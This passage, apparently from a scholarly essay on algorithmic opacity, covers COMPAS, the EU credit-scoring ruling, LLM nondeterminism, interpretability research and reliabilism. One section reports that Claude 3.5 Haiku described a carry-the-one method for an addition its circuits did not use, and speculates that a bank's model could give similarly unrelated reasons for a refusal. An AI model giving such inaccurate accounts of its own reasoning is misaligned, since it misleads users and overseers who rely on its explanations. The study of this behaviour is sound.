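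This is good evidence that the published formula was incomplete, but the curve depends on assumptions. The researchers had none of the 12 items on vocation and education or the 10 on substance abuse that count towards the general score, so they couldn't check whether anyone in their data had the minimum score on those subscales, though it seemed likely that someone did. They call the curve a conjecture that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm.

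After subtracting the effect of age, they used several flexible learning methods to predict the rest of the score from people's criminal histories, but the predictions were poor. They concluded that COMPAS seems to depend only weakly on criminal history, though they also listed other possible explanations, including errors in their records and a different way of counting offences. The missing survey answers may also matter a great deal. No analysis of this log can recover their effect, but someone who had the answers might predict the score better.

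### Two disputes about what COMPAS computes

ProPublica concluded that Black defendants received higher scores after allowing for factors such as sex and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues repeated its analysis and got the same result, but they object that ProPublica sorted defendants into only three broad age groups. Race and age are correlated in the data, so if a model handles age badly, some of the effect of age can appear as an effect of race. After they subtracted their own age curve, adding race reduced the error of each of their four prediction methods by only about 2 or 3%. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once one allows for age and criminal history.

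For every model they built that used race, they found one without it that was almost as accurate. As with the four functions that fit the former clerk's log, we can't tell from the records which kind of model is closer to the truth, so this result weakens ProPublica's claim about how COMPAS works without proving the opposite.

The company disputed much of the reconstruction. In a reply that Rudin and colleagues quote, it described the formula in the guide as "clearly informal" and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. The researchers answer that the formula is an equation, and that the company seems to concede their point about age. The company also objected that the researchers had counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the lower edge of the scores became somewhat clearer, and they now think that cleaner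 data might reveal the effect of criminal history.

Another disagreement was about how many inputs COMPAS uses. Rudin and colleagues had written that it relies on up to 137 items. The company equivant had already said in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study, that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and don't enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26. With fewer inputs, typing errors are less likely to affect that score. If staff enter 1% of items wrongly, about three in four questionnaires will contain at least one mistake among the 137 items, but fewer than one in four will contain a mistake among the 26 that can change the violence score.

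The company said that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring process, which would mean COMPAS was never secret from those agencies. The researchers replied that "the agency" doesn't include the person being scored.

It also said that COMPAS is a logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables, which means that the program computes a weighted sum and turns it into a probability. If so, publishing the formula would probably make the function easy to know, but outsiders can't confirm this while the formula remains secret. The test of disclosure has the same limitation in general. Until a company publishes its algorithm, it is equally hard to check a claim that the algorithm is simple or a claim that nobody would understand it.

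### Is a formula an explanation?

European courts have had to decide what people should be told about secret algorithms used to assess them. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. The contract would have cost 10 euros a month, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and a court in Vienna thought this should include the mathematical formula behind the score.

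In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on the case (C-203/22). Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that the company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The customer should be able to tell which of her personal data the company used and how far different data would have changed the result.

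That last requirement concerns the function near the customer's own input. In the eight-row loan table, an applicant with a steady job, high debt and a past default needs to see her own row and the three rows that differ from hers by one answer. Most people could work out these four rows from the formula 2 × job − debt − default ≥ 1, because it involves only three questions. With a complicated formula, the customer might have to pay an expert to do so.

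The ruling therefore supports the distinction between secrecy and opacity, but mostly for Burrell's second form. It doesn't show that the function cannot be reconstructed, because a programmer who has the formula can compute as many neighbouring rows as the customer wants. The company can also supply those rows without publishing the formula. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

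A lender that uses a large neural network could meet part of this standard fairly easily by changing one item in the customer's data, running the network again and reporting the new score. Explaining the principles that the network applied is harder, since the lender may not know them. The ruling doesn't solve that problem, and the lender can't solve it by sending the customer the weights.

### Is technical opacity overstated?

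In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that people pay too much attention to algorithms that even their designers can't explain, and too little to ones that somebody deliberately hides. They think the importance of technical opacity is often overstated, because a company can disclose a lot about even the least explainable model, such as the characteristics of its training data and its main design choices.

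A principal-agent problem arises when someone who is supposed to act for others can serve their own interests instead. Cofone and Strandburg regard those who build and use decision-making algorithms as, to varying degrees, agents of the public. These agents may have good reasons for secrecy, but they may also use it to hide bias or poor work. Courts and regulators therefore shouldn't take claims about trade secrets or gaming at face value. Cofone and Strandburg count a strategic response as gaming only if it is socially undesirable and wins people results they don't deserve. An applicant who learns the loan rule is gaming the system if she conceals her debts, but not if she pays them off.

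They propose starting with *error profiles*, which show how an algorithm's mistakes are distributed across groups. A bank might, for example, wrongly refuse 5% of reliable borrowers in one district and 20% in another. Publishing these figures would reveal no trade secret and give applicants nothing to exploit, but it would give a regulator grounds to demand an explanation. If the bank couldn't justify the difference, it would have to disclose more. Disclosure could also vary by audience, so that a regulator might see details that competitors don't.

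This is a sensible answer to the excuse that disclosure is pointless when nobody can understand the model, but it isn't evidence that people can know the model's function. A regulator could have a complete error profile and a description of the training data and still be unable to fill in a single row of the table. She would know that something was wrong in the second district, but she couldn't certify that the algorithm never refuses a person with a steady job and low debt. Technical opacity is therefore less of an obstacle to holding a bank to account than people think, though it limits guarantees of that kind about as much as they expect.

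Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. He reasons that people build software for a purpose, and whoever puts it to use must have had reasons for deciding that it serves that purpose well enough, which others can examine. He attributes any remaining opacity to the power that a system's controllers have over the people it affects. He acknowledges the mathematical limits on analysing programs, but replies that engineers can design systems that avoid them, as the makers of aircraft software do when they guarantee that certain properties always hold.

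Kroll is persuasive about responsibility. A bank that chooses a network it can't analyse shouldn't be able to cite the network's complexity as an excuse. But the bank's choice doesn't make the network's function any easier to know.

### Secrecy as opacity to outsiders

One could object that there is little difference between secrecy and opacity, since a secret algorithm is opaque to anyone who doesn't know the secret. Opacity is relative to a person. Loomis didn't know COMPAS's function and couldn't work it out from what he had, so it made no difference to him whether a company was hiding a short formula or using a long one that nobody understood.

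This follows from the function account, which counts withheld information as one of two reasons why a person may not know a function. The account therefore conflicts with the claim by Páez (2025), in *Explainability of Algorithms*, that hiding an algorithm for proprietary reasons creates "an entirely different type" of opaqueness. On the function account, Loomis's ignorance and a programmer's ignorance of her own network are the same condition with different causes.

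But secrecy and opacity are still different. If the reconstruction is right, the effect of age on COMPAS scores is no longer opaque to anyone who has read about it, even though the company hasn't published it. VGG16 is opaque to everyone, though nobody is hiding it. Rudin and colleagues overlook this difference when they write, in their reply to the company, that "a model is a secret if it is a function we do not know". By that definition, VGG16 would be a secret, and COMPAS's use of age would have stopped being one once it was reconstructed, even if the company never disclosed it.

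The cause of the opacity also matters to anyone who wants to end it. According to the same reply, the company is trying to make its model public under a patent, which would protect its property without secrecy. If COMPAS were the small logistic regression that the company describes, a defendant's lawyer could then check a score with a calculator. If it were a large neural network, the lawyer could run it again with corrected answers, but might still be unable to tell the judge how it treats defendants in general.

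## How much of a neural network's function can be recovered?

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of a neural network's weights to learn something general about what the network does. Its researchers already have the weights that others try to recover from queries, and they usually settle for less than the proofs that formal verification requires. We should ask whether a network has one definite function, which isn't obvious for language models, before asking how much of that function they can describe.

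### Does a language model compute one fixed function?

A large language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The random choice is called *sampling*, and it is the main reason people get different answers when they ask the same question twice.

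Sampling fits the definition of a function well enough, because the random draws can count as inputs, as in any randomized algorithm. Users can also turn the randomness off by setting a number called the *temperature* to 0. The software then always takes the most probable token, so each text should have exactly one continuation.

In practice, a model may give dozens of different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, a model with open weights, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York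 City".

The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three digits adds 1,230 and 23.4 and gets 1,250. Because each addition is rounded, the order of the additions can change the total of a long sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1. When the researchers added the same eight numbers in many random orders, they got 102 different totals.

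A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, even when it always picks the most probable token, because the number of requests its server is handling varies. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums and therefore how it rounds them. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text. People often attribute the variation to chips doing many calculations at once and finishing them in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that a chip can repeat the same large multiplication on the same data 1,000 times and get exactly the same result every time.

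The researchers rewrote the relevant parts of the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another program for running language models, implemented the same idea.

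A language model on a server computes a function, but one of the inputs is how busy the server is, which users can neither choose nor see. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change the answers. The problem is worst for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain.

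A company can also replace the model. A reader who works in operations research, commenting on Eric Schliesser's (2026) essay *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, complains that changes to a product's training or surrounding software can significantly alter its results without warning to users. This is one user's complaint, but such changes would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on queries. Suppose a regulator queries a product for six months and the company replaces the model in the third month. Her log then contains results from two functions, and she can't tell from it which results came from which. With open weights, she could avoid this problem by querying an unchanged copy on her own computer.

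### Reproducing an old output

Schliesser worries about what happens after something goes wrong. Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators can work backwards from a crash to its cause. He says that language models have no equivalent, and that investigators may never be sure which instructions or internal states led to a harmful output. To reproduce a past output exactly, they would need:

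- the exact version of the weights
- the whole input, including earlier messages, any documents the software looked up, and any instructions that the company added out of the user's sight
- the temperature and other sampling settings, with the random numbers the software drew
- the version of the software, the precision of its arithmetic, and the type and number of processors
- the size of the batch at each step, unless the software makes this irrelevant

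Schliesser wonders whether self-monitoring is possible at a reasonable cost. Most of this list takes little storage, and the internal states can be left out because anyone with the weights can recompute them. Interpreting those states is harder. An investigator who reruns the model has, like Beisbart's super-scientist Susan, one input, one output and every step in between, but may still not know why the output was harmful or which other inputs would produce something similar.

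### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known case in which researchers got much further involves a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Their main network was a transformer, like a large language model, but had only one layer and a little over 200,000 weights.

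The table for this task has 113² = 12,769 rows, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. The network soon got all of these right but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the other rows rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

Little about the function was unknown, since the researchers had chosen it and a computer could check every row in moments. But nobody knew how the weights produced correct answers to problems that weren't in the training data.

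The network turns out to work rather like a set of dials. Imagine a dial with 113 marks and a hand that starts at the top. To add *a* and *b*, move the hand *a* steps and then *b* more. If the hand passes the top, it has gone once around the dial, which takes care of subtracting 113. To test a possible answer *c*, move the hand back *c* steps and see how close it is to the top. The network uses five such dials, on which each step moves the hand by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks. It gives each possible answer the score

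score(*c*) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where αₖ is the importance of dial *k*, and it outputs the answer with the highest score. The cosine is 1 when the hand is exactly at the top, and on all five dials this happens only for the right answer.

With only one dial, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, which scores 1 on every dial. The wrong answer 45 is eight steps higher, and on dial 14 eight steps move the hand 112 marks, one short of a full turn, so 45 scores 0.998. On dial 35, however, 45 scores −0.99. If all five dials counted equally, 45 would score about 1.4 in total and 37 would score 5.

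The first weights turn each number into sines and cosines. The middle of the network combines them using the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and the last weights subtract *c* from the angle *x* + *y* and add up the results.

Nanda and colleagues tested this description in several ways:

- They fitted the formula to the network's scores for all 113 possible answers in all 12,769 rows, about 1.4 million numbers. It explained 95% of the variance.
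- Of the 512 hidden units, 433 mostly followed a single dial. Replacing their outputs with simple formulas increased the network's loss, a measure of its error, by only 3% and didn't affect its accuracy.
- Removing any one of the five dials from the scores made the network much worse. Removing everything except the dials reduced its loss by 70%.
- When they instead removed the dials' ten sine and cosine components from the hidden units' activity, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

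The interventions are stronger evidence than the good fit, because they show that the network depends on the dials and on little else. But the 70% improvement also shows that the formula isn't exactly the network's function, since the formula is better at addition. Someone studying the network's mistakes would be most interested in the 5% of the variance that the formula leaves out, and could find the mistakes by checking all 12,769 rows.

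The formula also helped explain how the network learned. The researchers measured how much the network relied on the dials at each stage of training. It memorised examples for about 1,400 passes, built up the dials until about pass 9,400, and then lost what it had memorised. The sudden rise in accuracy came in this last stage, when the dials were already in place. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the case to show that interpretability research can reveal how networks learn as well as how they process information. In Boge's terms, such research reduces both how-opacity and what-opacity.

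Other networks may do the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks with different designs or training settings learn different mechanisms for modular addition, much as slow-add1 and slow-add2 are different procedures for ordinary addition. The paper argues that these networks share a more abstract algorithm.

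Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits to do much harder tasks. They also had the advantage of knowing what the network was supposed to compute.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Such models are hard to interpret partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a set of 30 million *features* to stand in for some of the model's layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it".

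*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, explains the method. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features influence which others, and remove the parts that hardly affect the output. The graph describes the replacement model, which isn't a perfect copy of the original, so they treat the graph as a hypothesis about how the original works. They test this by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

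For example, the model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin", so the model does not rely only on a memorised answer. The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model's answer became "Sacramento".

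For 36 + 59, the graph splits into two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer as "near 92". The other uses only the last digits and a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model answers 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph doesn't show the model using it. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. An applicant who asked a bank's language model why it had refused her might likewise get a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the refusal.

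The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of a journal called *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5, and the model correctly predicts 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction became 1998. The reuse of this feature outside explicit sums is a general fact about the model that someone looking at its outputs one at a time would have trouble noticing.

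Lindsey and colleagues say that such graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Because they chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying, this figure doesn't measure how much of the model's function they recovered. They call their examples existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not how widely. When they studied rhyming, for instance, they found features for the planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated the features for a different word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

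These tests are a good reason to believe the explanations of particular outputs, and they support some predictions about other inputs. Someone who has seen the Dallas graph can reasonably expect the model to handle other Texan cities the same way, but she would have to check, because the model may have memorised the answer for some of them.

### Which internal states can a model put into words?

A more recent approach looks for patterns that hold across many prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) compares language models with a theory of the human brain. The theory holds that a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing goes on without our knowledge. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates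 the difference with a person who can describe her plan to go shopping but not how her brain adjusts her posture.

The researchers used a tool they call the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which show how much each output of a system changes when one of its internal numbers changes slightly. The biologist Deric Bownds (2026) writes in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures the effect of an internal state on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. It identifies concepts the model is ready to put into words, even if it hasn't yet done so. The researchers call the set of these states the *J-space*. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place it in a band of the model's middle layers.

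The lens measures effects on outputs, so it provides better evidence than a correlation between an internal state and a word. But it averages those effects across contexts, so a state that makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half has an average effect of zero. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote it, in several rounds, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. This outside criticism is useful, but it isn't an independent replication.

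Bownds writes that, in this view, most of the model's processing remains automatic and inaccessible. So even a complete description of the J-space would leave out most of what happens between input and output. A regulator could use it to learn which concepts a bank's model was about to mention when it refused an applicant, but the model might treat two groups of applicants differently because of processing that never reaches the J-space.

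### How hard is it to find a circuit?

The methods so far depend on researchers' skill and patience. Many people would like a program that automatically finds the important part of any network. A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out some behaviour. If a small circuit could reproduce a network's output, people could study that circuit and ignore the rest of the network.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard this search is in the worst case for multilayer perceptrons, plain networks that are also a component of transformers. One problem they consider is to find, given a network, an input *x* and a number *u*, a circuit of at most *u* units that gives the same output as the whole network for *x*. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, like the regulator's question about whether a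 Boolean circuit ever outputs 1. They also show that it remains hard for networks with few layers, and rule out several kinds of fast approximation.

A circuit that works for one input explains only one row of the table. A *global* circuit has to match the network on every input, and finding one is harder still. A person can check a circuit for one input by running it, but to check a global circuit she has to rule out a disagreement on any input. That is already a hard problem, and she may have to solve it for a huge number of possible circuits. Adolfi and colleagues point out that in practice, people can translate the one-input problem into a logical formula and use programs that often solve such formulas quickly, but no efficient translation of this kind exists for the global problem unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false.

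Some easier problems are still useful. One is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which gives the right output for *x* and contains at least one unit it can't do without. A computer can find one quickly by removing units from the network one at a time until the output for *x* changes, then restoring the last unit removed. Many of the circuit's other units may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular method from 2023, which also removes components one by one, succeeds because it solves problems of this kind. They also think this helps to explain *interpretability illusions*, in which a circuit matches the network on the inputs that researchers tested but not on others.

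The theorems cover the worst case, so trained networks might be easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but think the evidence so far is against it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes some of this evidence. Researchers looking for the circuit behind a behaviour can get a substantially different one if they replace their examples with others that mean the same thing, or just paraphrase their prompts.

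The circuits may be correct despite this kind of instability. If a network has several circuits that can each produce a behaviour on their own, different examples may lead researchers to different ones. But finding one of them doesn't show that the network would behave differently without it.

Researchers are trying to add guarantees to circuit analysis. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. *Certified Circuits* mentions work by Hadad and colleagues that uses verification to certify that a given circuit still matches its network when the input changes slightly.

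### Is there always a short description to find?

The gaps in what researchers have recovered may remain only because nobody has found the right descriptions yet, which fits Beisbart's remark that researchers *currently* lack them. Alternatively, some networks may have learned functions for which no short description exists, in which case better tools will help only up to a point.

A recent study of multiplication supports the first interpretation. After the success with modular addition, researchers looked for a similar rule in networks that multiply modulo a prime number. These networks seemed to use every frequency instead of just a few, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this result came from analysing the networks with a mathematical tool that suits addition but not multiplication. With a more suitable tool, a few frequencies stand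 out, as they do for addition.

The rule the network finds turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, they can be multiplied by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, because 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. Once the network has the exponents, it can add them on dials as before.

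These networks did have a short description, though the earlier work hadn't found it. A failed search is weak evidence that no such description exists, especially when the search may have used the wrong tool. Some of the failures with language models are also known to come from the tool used. Circuit tracing, for example, takes as given a model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and doesn't explain them. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku produces the opposite of "small", an important step works by changing these patterns, so their method can't detect it.

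But modular arithmetic is a favourable case, because mathematicians knew short rules for it long before anyone trained a network on it. Nobody has a short rule for writing a good letter or summarising a contract, which is one reason engineers train networks for such tasks. Much of what a language model learns is also arbitrary. No rule derives "Austin" from "Texas", so any complete description of the model's answers about capitals has to include a list.

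A model that relies on lists of this sort can still be understood. The Dallas example combines a short rule, "find the state, then its capital", with two lists that anyone could read. If a whole language model consisted of readable rules and lists, its description might fill a library, but a regulator could look up the part she needed. However, much of a model's behaviour may instead result from many small influences that follow no rule and that nobody can sort into separate entries, which would make it opaque. This possibility is close to Søgaard's idea of a problem without a sparse solution.

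"Short description" is also ambiguous. The training program for the modular addition network, with its settings and random numbers, is a short description of the network, because anyone could run it on suitable software and get the same 200,000 weights, and therefore the same function. But they wouldn't learn about the dials by reading the program. The formula with five cosines is useful because people can reason with it. They can see, for example, why 45 nearly ties with 37 on one dial and why this doesn't matter. So the second interpretation should be that some networks have no *usable* description of a manageable size, which could be true even of a network with a very short training program.

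It would be hard to prove that a particular network is like this, because usability is even harder to measure than Kolmogorov complexity, but one good description would be enough to refute the claim. The results on circuits also raise the possibility that a network contains a small circuit that computes its whole function but that nobody can find in a reasonable time. People would have no way to tell this network apart from one that has no such circuit.

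The evidence fits the first interpretation best where the task has a simple structure. For language models the evidence is inconclusive, and each interpretation may be true of different parts of the same model. It would help to know whether the share of prompts researchers can explain keeps growing as their tools improve, and whether their explanations correctly predict outputs for inputs the researchers haven't tried.

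The remaining few percent matter under either interpretation. Suppose researchers found a short rule that explained 95% of the variance in the output of a bank's network, and that the rule always approved people with a steady job and low debt. The regulator would still need a proof that the network never differs from the rule enough to refuse one of those people.

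## Can one justifiably rely on an algorithm whose function is unknown?

People rely on many things that nobody fully understands. Paracetamol has relieved pain for decades, although researchers still don't know exactly how it works. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use this example to argue that trust doesn't require understanding. We trust the drug because of the clinical trials and the agencies that review them. A bank that can't analyse its network might similarly defend it by pointing out how well it has worked so far.

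### Trusting the process instead of checking the steps

Durán and Formanek define opacity in terms of steps that nobody can survey. If a scientist could believe a simulation's result only after checking every step, she could hardly ever believe one. To avoid this consequence, they propose *computational reliabilism*, which they adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. He compared this to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. On Durán and Formanek's version, a scientist's belief in a result is justified if a reliable simulation produced it, even if she couldn't follow the calculation.

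Goldman requires only that the process be reliable, not that anyone show it is. Durán and Formanek think this ignores how much effort scientists put into testing their simulations. In their view, a scientist who cites a test as evidence of reliability needs reasons to trust the test, though she doesn't have to justify each step of the computation. Reliability can also depend on other processes. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from a random arrangement of residents, and a faulty random number generator would make its results untrustworthy. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

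They accept four kinds of evidence:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves the model's equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- *Robustness analysis.* Scientists check whether quite different models give the same result. Ajelli and colleagues simulated an epidemic in Italy with one model that tracked individuals and another that tracked groups connected by travel. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the share of people affected was 5 to 10% larger in the model of groups.
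- *A history of successes and failures.* Programmers know which techniques have worked before and which haven't.
- *Expert knowledge.* Experts choose the model's assumptions and judge which results are plausible.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak evidence by itself that an algorithm is reliable, and verification and validation much stronger. But verification requires something to verify the program against. A climate program can be checked against the equations it is supposed to solve, but there are no such equations for a neural network trained on old loan files. Some of the best evidence that simulations are reliable is therefore unavailable for networks.

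*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning. Durán groups the evidence into technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge, and the outcome of debate among scientists and others, and argues that technical performance isn't enough. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photos to distinguish criminals from non-criminals, with an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result wasn't due to overfitting. Durán replies that the network has no connection to any theory of crime, so its output doesn't justify believing that someone is a criminal. He also doubts that its accuracy would hold up on a larger and more varied set of photos.

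The doubt about other photos seems more important for a reliabilist. If the network were right about faces wherever anyone tried it, it would be odd for a reliabilist to reject its outputs merely because no theory explained them. The missing theory matters because, without it, there is no reason to expect the network to work on photos collected in a different way.

### What do 3,000 successes show?

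An algorithm's reliability depends on its input-output function but is much less informative than the function itself. Let *f*(*x*) be the algorithm's output for an input *x*, and *g*(*x*) the correct answer. If inputs are drawn at random from some distribution, the algorithm's reliability is the probability that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*). Someone can estimate this probability without being able to say what *f* does in general.

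Suppose a tester tries 3,000 independently chosen inputs and finds no failures. If the algorithm fails on a share *p* of inputs, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. For *p* = 0.001, it is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497,

or just under 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, *n* trials without a failure give a limit of about 3/*n*.

This holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the ones she tested, and only if she can recognise a failure. A bank often can't, because when it refuses an applicant, it doesn't find out whether they would have repaid the loan. Its records therefore show the bad loans it approved but not the good ones it refused.

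Like the guarantee in PAC learning, the limit applies to an average, so errors can be much more frequent in small groups. If 1% of applicants belong to some group, an algorithm that was wrong about a tenth of them and about nobody else would have an overall failure rate of only 0.1%. It is unclear whether a verdict about a member of this group comes from a process that fails one time in a thousand or one time in ten. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Any output belongs to many classes, some broader than others, and their failure rates can differ.

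Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives a medical example of the problem. If a doctor recommends one treatment and a machine learning system recommends another, computational reliabilism suggests following whichever is more reliable. But the doctor may be more reliable for patients with one disease and the system for the population as a whole, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other. Hatherley adds that studies' claims that such systems outperform experts have typically turned out to be exaggerated or misleading.

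Some errors also matter more than others. Durán mentions Humphreys's objection that reliability depends on the quality of an algorithm's outputs as well as on how often they are right. A few very serious errors might therefore make an algorithm unreliable, even if they hardly affect how often it is right.

Computational reliabilism is compatible with the function account. The output of a well-tested network could justify a loan officer's belief that an applicant will probably default, even though nobody knows the network's function. But 3,000 successes don't justify the belief that the network *never* refuses someone with a steady job and low debt. They don't justify beliefs about causes either. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) compares two models that both predict a phenomenon perfectly, though only one matches its real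 structure. A scientist with the matching model has a true belief about the structure only by luck, because the other model would have passed the same tests. Knowing the whole function wouldn't help her, since the two models' outputs are the same.

### What happens when the inputs change?

The unknown part of the function becomes a problem when rare inputs become common. At the bank branch, for example, one form in five had a warning sign, 1,000 times the rate elsewhere, so the observer's rule could fail 1,000 times as often.

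If no kind of input becomes more than *k* times as common, the failure rate can't become more than *k* times as high. This guarantee is useless for inputs that never occurred before, because *k* then has no limit. Someone who knew the function could check what it does with the new inputs before anyone relied on it, but someone who knows only the track record has to run new trials.

Hatherley describes several causes of such changes, which researchers call *dataset shift*. A hospital may change the software that stores its records, so the same information reaches the system in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring different health problems. A celebrity's diagnosis may lead many more people to ask for a test.

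A change in the mix of inputs can make a label less reliable even if the algorithm stays equally accurate for each kind of person. Wu and Zhang's photos show about 1,120 people with no criminal convictions and roughly 730 who were wanted or convicted. If the network is right about 95% of each group, about 93% of the people it labels criminals in this sample were in fact wanted or convicted. In a population where one person in 100 is a criminal, the figure would be only 16%, because there would be far more innocent people to mislabel.

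Networks can also be right for reasons that don't carry over to new inputs. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* describes a network that detects cancer in medical images by using non-medical information that somebody accidentally left in them. The network may be very accurate until a hospital gives it images without that information. As with the tanks and the weather, someone who knew the function could foresee the problem.

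*How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) describes a similar problem with a neural network that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death. Doctors hoped to use such predictions to decide which patients could safely recover at home. The network was the most accurate of the models researchers tried. But a more readable model, trained on the same data, had learned that patients with asthma had a very low risk of dying. This was true of past patients because hospitals put people with asthma straight into intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and decided not to use the network.

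More tests on past patients wouldn't have revealed the danger, since the prediction was right about them. One general fact about the function, that asthma lowers the predicted risk, was enough to make doctors suspicious. The researchers needed medical knowledge to see what was wrong, but they didn't need to know the rest of the function.

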